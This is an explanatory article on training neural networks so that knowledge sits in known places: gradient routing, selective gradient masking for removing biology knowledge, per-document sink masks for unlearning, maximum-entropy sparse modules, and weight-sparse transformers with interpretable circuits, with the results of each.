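Suppose a network's score for a cat image is w1 + w2 + w3 + w4, the correct score is 1, and all four weights start at 0. The region for cats is w3 and w4. The error is half the squared difference between the score and 1, so the gradient for every weight is the score minus 1. Each training step subtracts 0.25 times the gradient from each weight that the mask allows to change.

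| Training image | Gradient for each weight | Mask | Weights afterward | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labeled cat | −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| labeled cat | −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.75 |
| cat without a label | −0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.4375, 0.4375 | 1 |

Deleting the region (w3 and w4) now lowers the score to 0.125. The unlabeled image raised w1 and w2 only slightly, because the region already produced most of the correct score. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it depends on training the region first. If the unlabeled image had come first, all four weights would have risen to 0.25, training on the labeled images would have changed nothing, and deleting the region would have left a score of 0.5.

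Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to data filtering, which means leaving the labeled examples out of training. The researchers tested both on a small language model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew as more text was routed.

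The region can also come to encode unintended features. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, shows how unspecific the region can be. They routed 20 terms, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The model had probably come to rely on the region for ordinary text too, since nothing in the training prevented this. The removal looked selective only after the researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and then retrained it on two biology documents. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original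 value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the units' activations, which disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets labeled text change some weights outside the region. The new method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the protected weights. It also trains the network to manage without the region:

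| Training text | How the network runs | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| labeled as the topic | whole network | the region only |
| known to be about something else | with the region set to zero | all others |
| everything else | whole network | all |

In one experiment, researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. For comparison, they also trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science (the strict filter).

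The table gives the damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means the model performs only as well as an ordinary one trained with 38 percent less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering improved general knowledge (a negative penalty) because more training on other subjects replaced the missing articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and reduced general knowledge only a little, but it greatly reduced knowledge of neighboring sciences. For someone who wants to keep medicine, the weak filter is a serious alternative to SGTM.

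SGTM's advantage should be greatest when labels are missing. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. With 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, the model ended up as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 percent (965,000/144,000,000). Filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

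The researchers then tried to teach the models biology again, using equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as one trained on all of Wikipedia:

- 50 steps after RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representation of unwanted text
- 325 steps after weak filtering
- 350 steps after strict filtering or SGTM

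The SGTM model resisted relearning about as well as a model that had never seen the articles. Part of its advantage over the weakly filtered model came from being slightly worse overall. Compared with a weakly filtered model of the same general ability, it took about as many steps to relearn biology, and its biology loss fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

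The region is much less useful as a biology module. The model had a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology before the deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. Looser masking and a larger region reduced this penalty to 30 percent, but deletion then raised it to only 88 percent, compared with 99 percent in the original setup. A developer who wants both a full model for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else therefore has to accept that the full model will be somewhat weaker at biology and the safe one will keep some of that ability.

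All these results measure how well the models predict text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and a user could still supply the missing biological information in a prompt.

### A mask for every document

Giving each topic its own region becomes impractical with millions of topics. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let documents share units in different combinations. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 units that were always on and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". They used each article's title to select a random set of 100 sinks, and switched off the rest of the pool while training on that article.

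Facts from a single article end up in the sinks without gradient masks to force them there. The always-on units receive updates from every article, and these updates interfere with one another. A given set of sinks receives far fewer conflicting updates, so it learns such a fact before the always-on units do, which leaves them little to learn. Facts repeated across many articles accumulate in the always-on units.

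The researchers made the model forget an article by running it with the sinks of the most similar other article. They tested recall by comparing the probability of a correct answer with those of plausible wrong ones. The model lost facts that appeared only in the forgotten article and kept facts that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged recall of both kinds of fact at similar rates. The model also matched an ordinary transformer on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0 percent accuracy against the transformer's 55.5 percent.

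In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books shared one set of sinks. With those sinks switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

These tests switched the sinks off without erasing them, so the information was still in the weights. Anyone with the weights and the rule that turns titles into masks could switch an article back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest zeroing an article's sinks to remove it permanently, but each sink is shared by about 6,000,000 × 100/8,000 = 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's sinks would also remove about 1 percent of every other article's sinks. After 80 such deletions, only (1 − 100/8,000)^80, or about 37 percent, of the pool would remain. The design therefore suits a company that keeps its weights private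 better than one that publishes them.

### Modules that stay uncertain

The main difficulty in reusing a module is that it may assign every input to its own class, as h4 does when it labels every image "dog". In *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) train subnetworks to avoid this. Each subnetwork learns to classify inputs from its own classes and to be as uncertain as possible about inputs from the others, which with ten classes means giving each class a probability of 10 percent. Repeatedly pruning the smallest weights then makes the subnetwork sparse.

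Uncertain modules are easy to combine. If the dog module scores every class equally on a cat image, averaging its scores with the cat module's still ranks "cat" first. Caso and colleagues also add the modules' weights together, which is riskier because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights. For simpler networks, they found paths of equally good weights connecting the modules, which helps to justify the addition. They report high accuracy on the chosen classes and little leakage to others, and the combined networks often perform as well as one trained on all the classes.

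The paper assumes that networks "implicitly learn class-specific functional modules". Its results can't confirm this, because its training objective creates the modules.

### Transformers with almost no connections

Weight-sparse training leaves a network with so few connections that the location of a behavior, though not fixed in advance, should be easy to find afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

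For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, researchers learned a mask that kept as few parts of the model as possible and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The parts kept for a task form its circuit. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts from the full sparse model badly damaged performance on the task.

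The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One MLP unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit.

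A second circuit seemed to measure how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because it concerned inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

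Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because graphics chips work best on dense blocks of numbers. Researchers haven't scaled the method past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and in harder tasks concepts are still spread over several units. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says that having to train interpretable models from scratch is a downside they accept in return for very clean circuits.

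Finding the right circuit is difficult even in a sparse model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 parts were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

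Another test used sentences with two names of opposite gender, in which the right pronoun referred to the first. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 found an accurate circuit, but many of those circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun for 81 percent of those same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. The replication mostly replaced the parts left out of the circuit with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the problem worse. Its criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training.

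### Labels and shared features

Routing confines a topic to the region the developer chose if the labels cover the topic, or if the region absorbs the examples they miss. Labels for "biology article" are easy to get, but most concepts a network uses have no labels, and some have no name. Labels can be poor even for important topics. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 percent of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

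Ghosal and colleagues label documents by source, which avoids the need to recognize topics because every document has a source. But this suits requests to remove a source rather than a topic. Switching off one article can't remove a fact that a hundred others repeat, because the method is designed to store such facts in the shared units. All these labels also have to exist before training. If someone later asks to remove a topic that cuts across the chosen regions or sources, the developer has to search the trained network for the weights that encode it.

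Shared features would remain a problem even with better labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. A network that had seen only half of the digits could reconstruct the other half well, so the two halves have features in common. The researchers still stored 0 to 4 in the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 in the rest by using routing and a penalty on large values. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers could draw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The network presumably had to learn the common strokes twice, once for each half of the digits.

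A developer can therefore store shared features twice, which uses up capacity, or only once. A single copy inside the region is deleted along with the topic, while a single copy outside it makes the topic easier to relearn. Absorption makes it harder to control where these features are stored. In the four-weight example, w3 and w4 would also absorb most of what the network could learn from an unlabeled picture of a lynx, even if the developer wanted to keep that knowledge. The same effect that absorbs mislabeled biology may explain part of SGTM's 38 percent penalty in the neighboring sciences. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

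### What carries over to ordinary networks

Networks with known locations are useful for testing methods, as Boglioni and colleagues did with LACUNA, although ordinary training may store data quite differently.

The routing results show that a network can perform well in general with a topic confined to a small part of it. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can also perform well with hardly any class-selective units. Accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of where a network keeps a class, and the ordinary training loss has no term that rewards keeping a class in one place.

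Sparse transformers may reveal more about ordinary models, because they are trained on the same task and data and nobody chooses the locations. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and ordinary models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much overlap as between two ordinary models trained from different seeds. They also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit of this kind had a weaker effect.

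This is good evidence that the ordinary model has a usable direction for the type of quotation mark, but it doesn't identify the weights that compute that direction. Descriptions of single weights also carry over poorly to ordinary models, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found far fewer reliable ones there than in sparse models.
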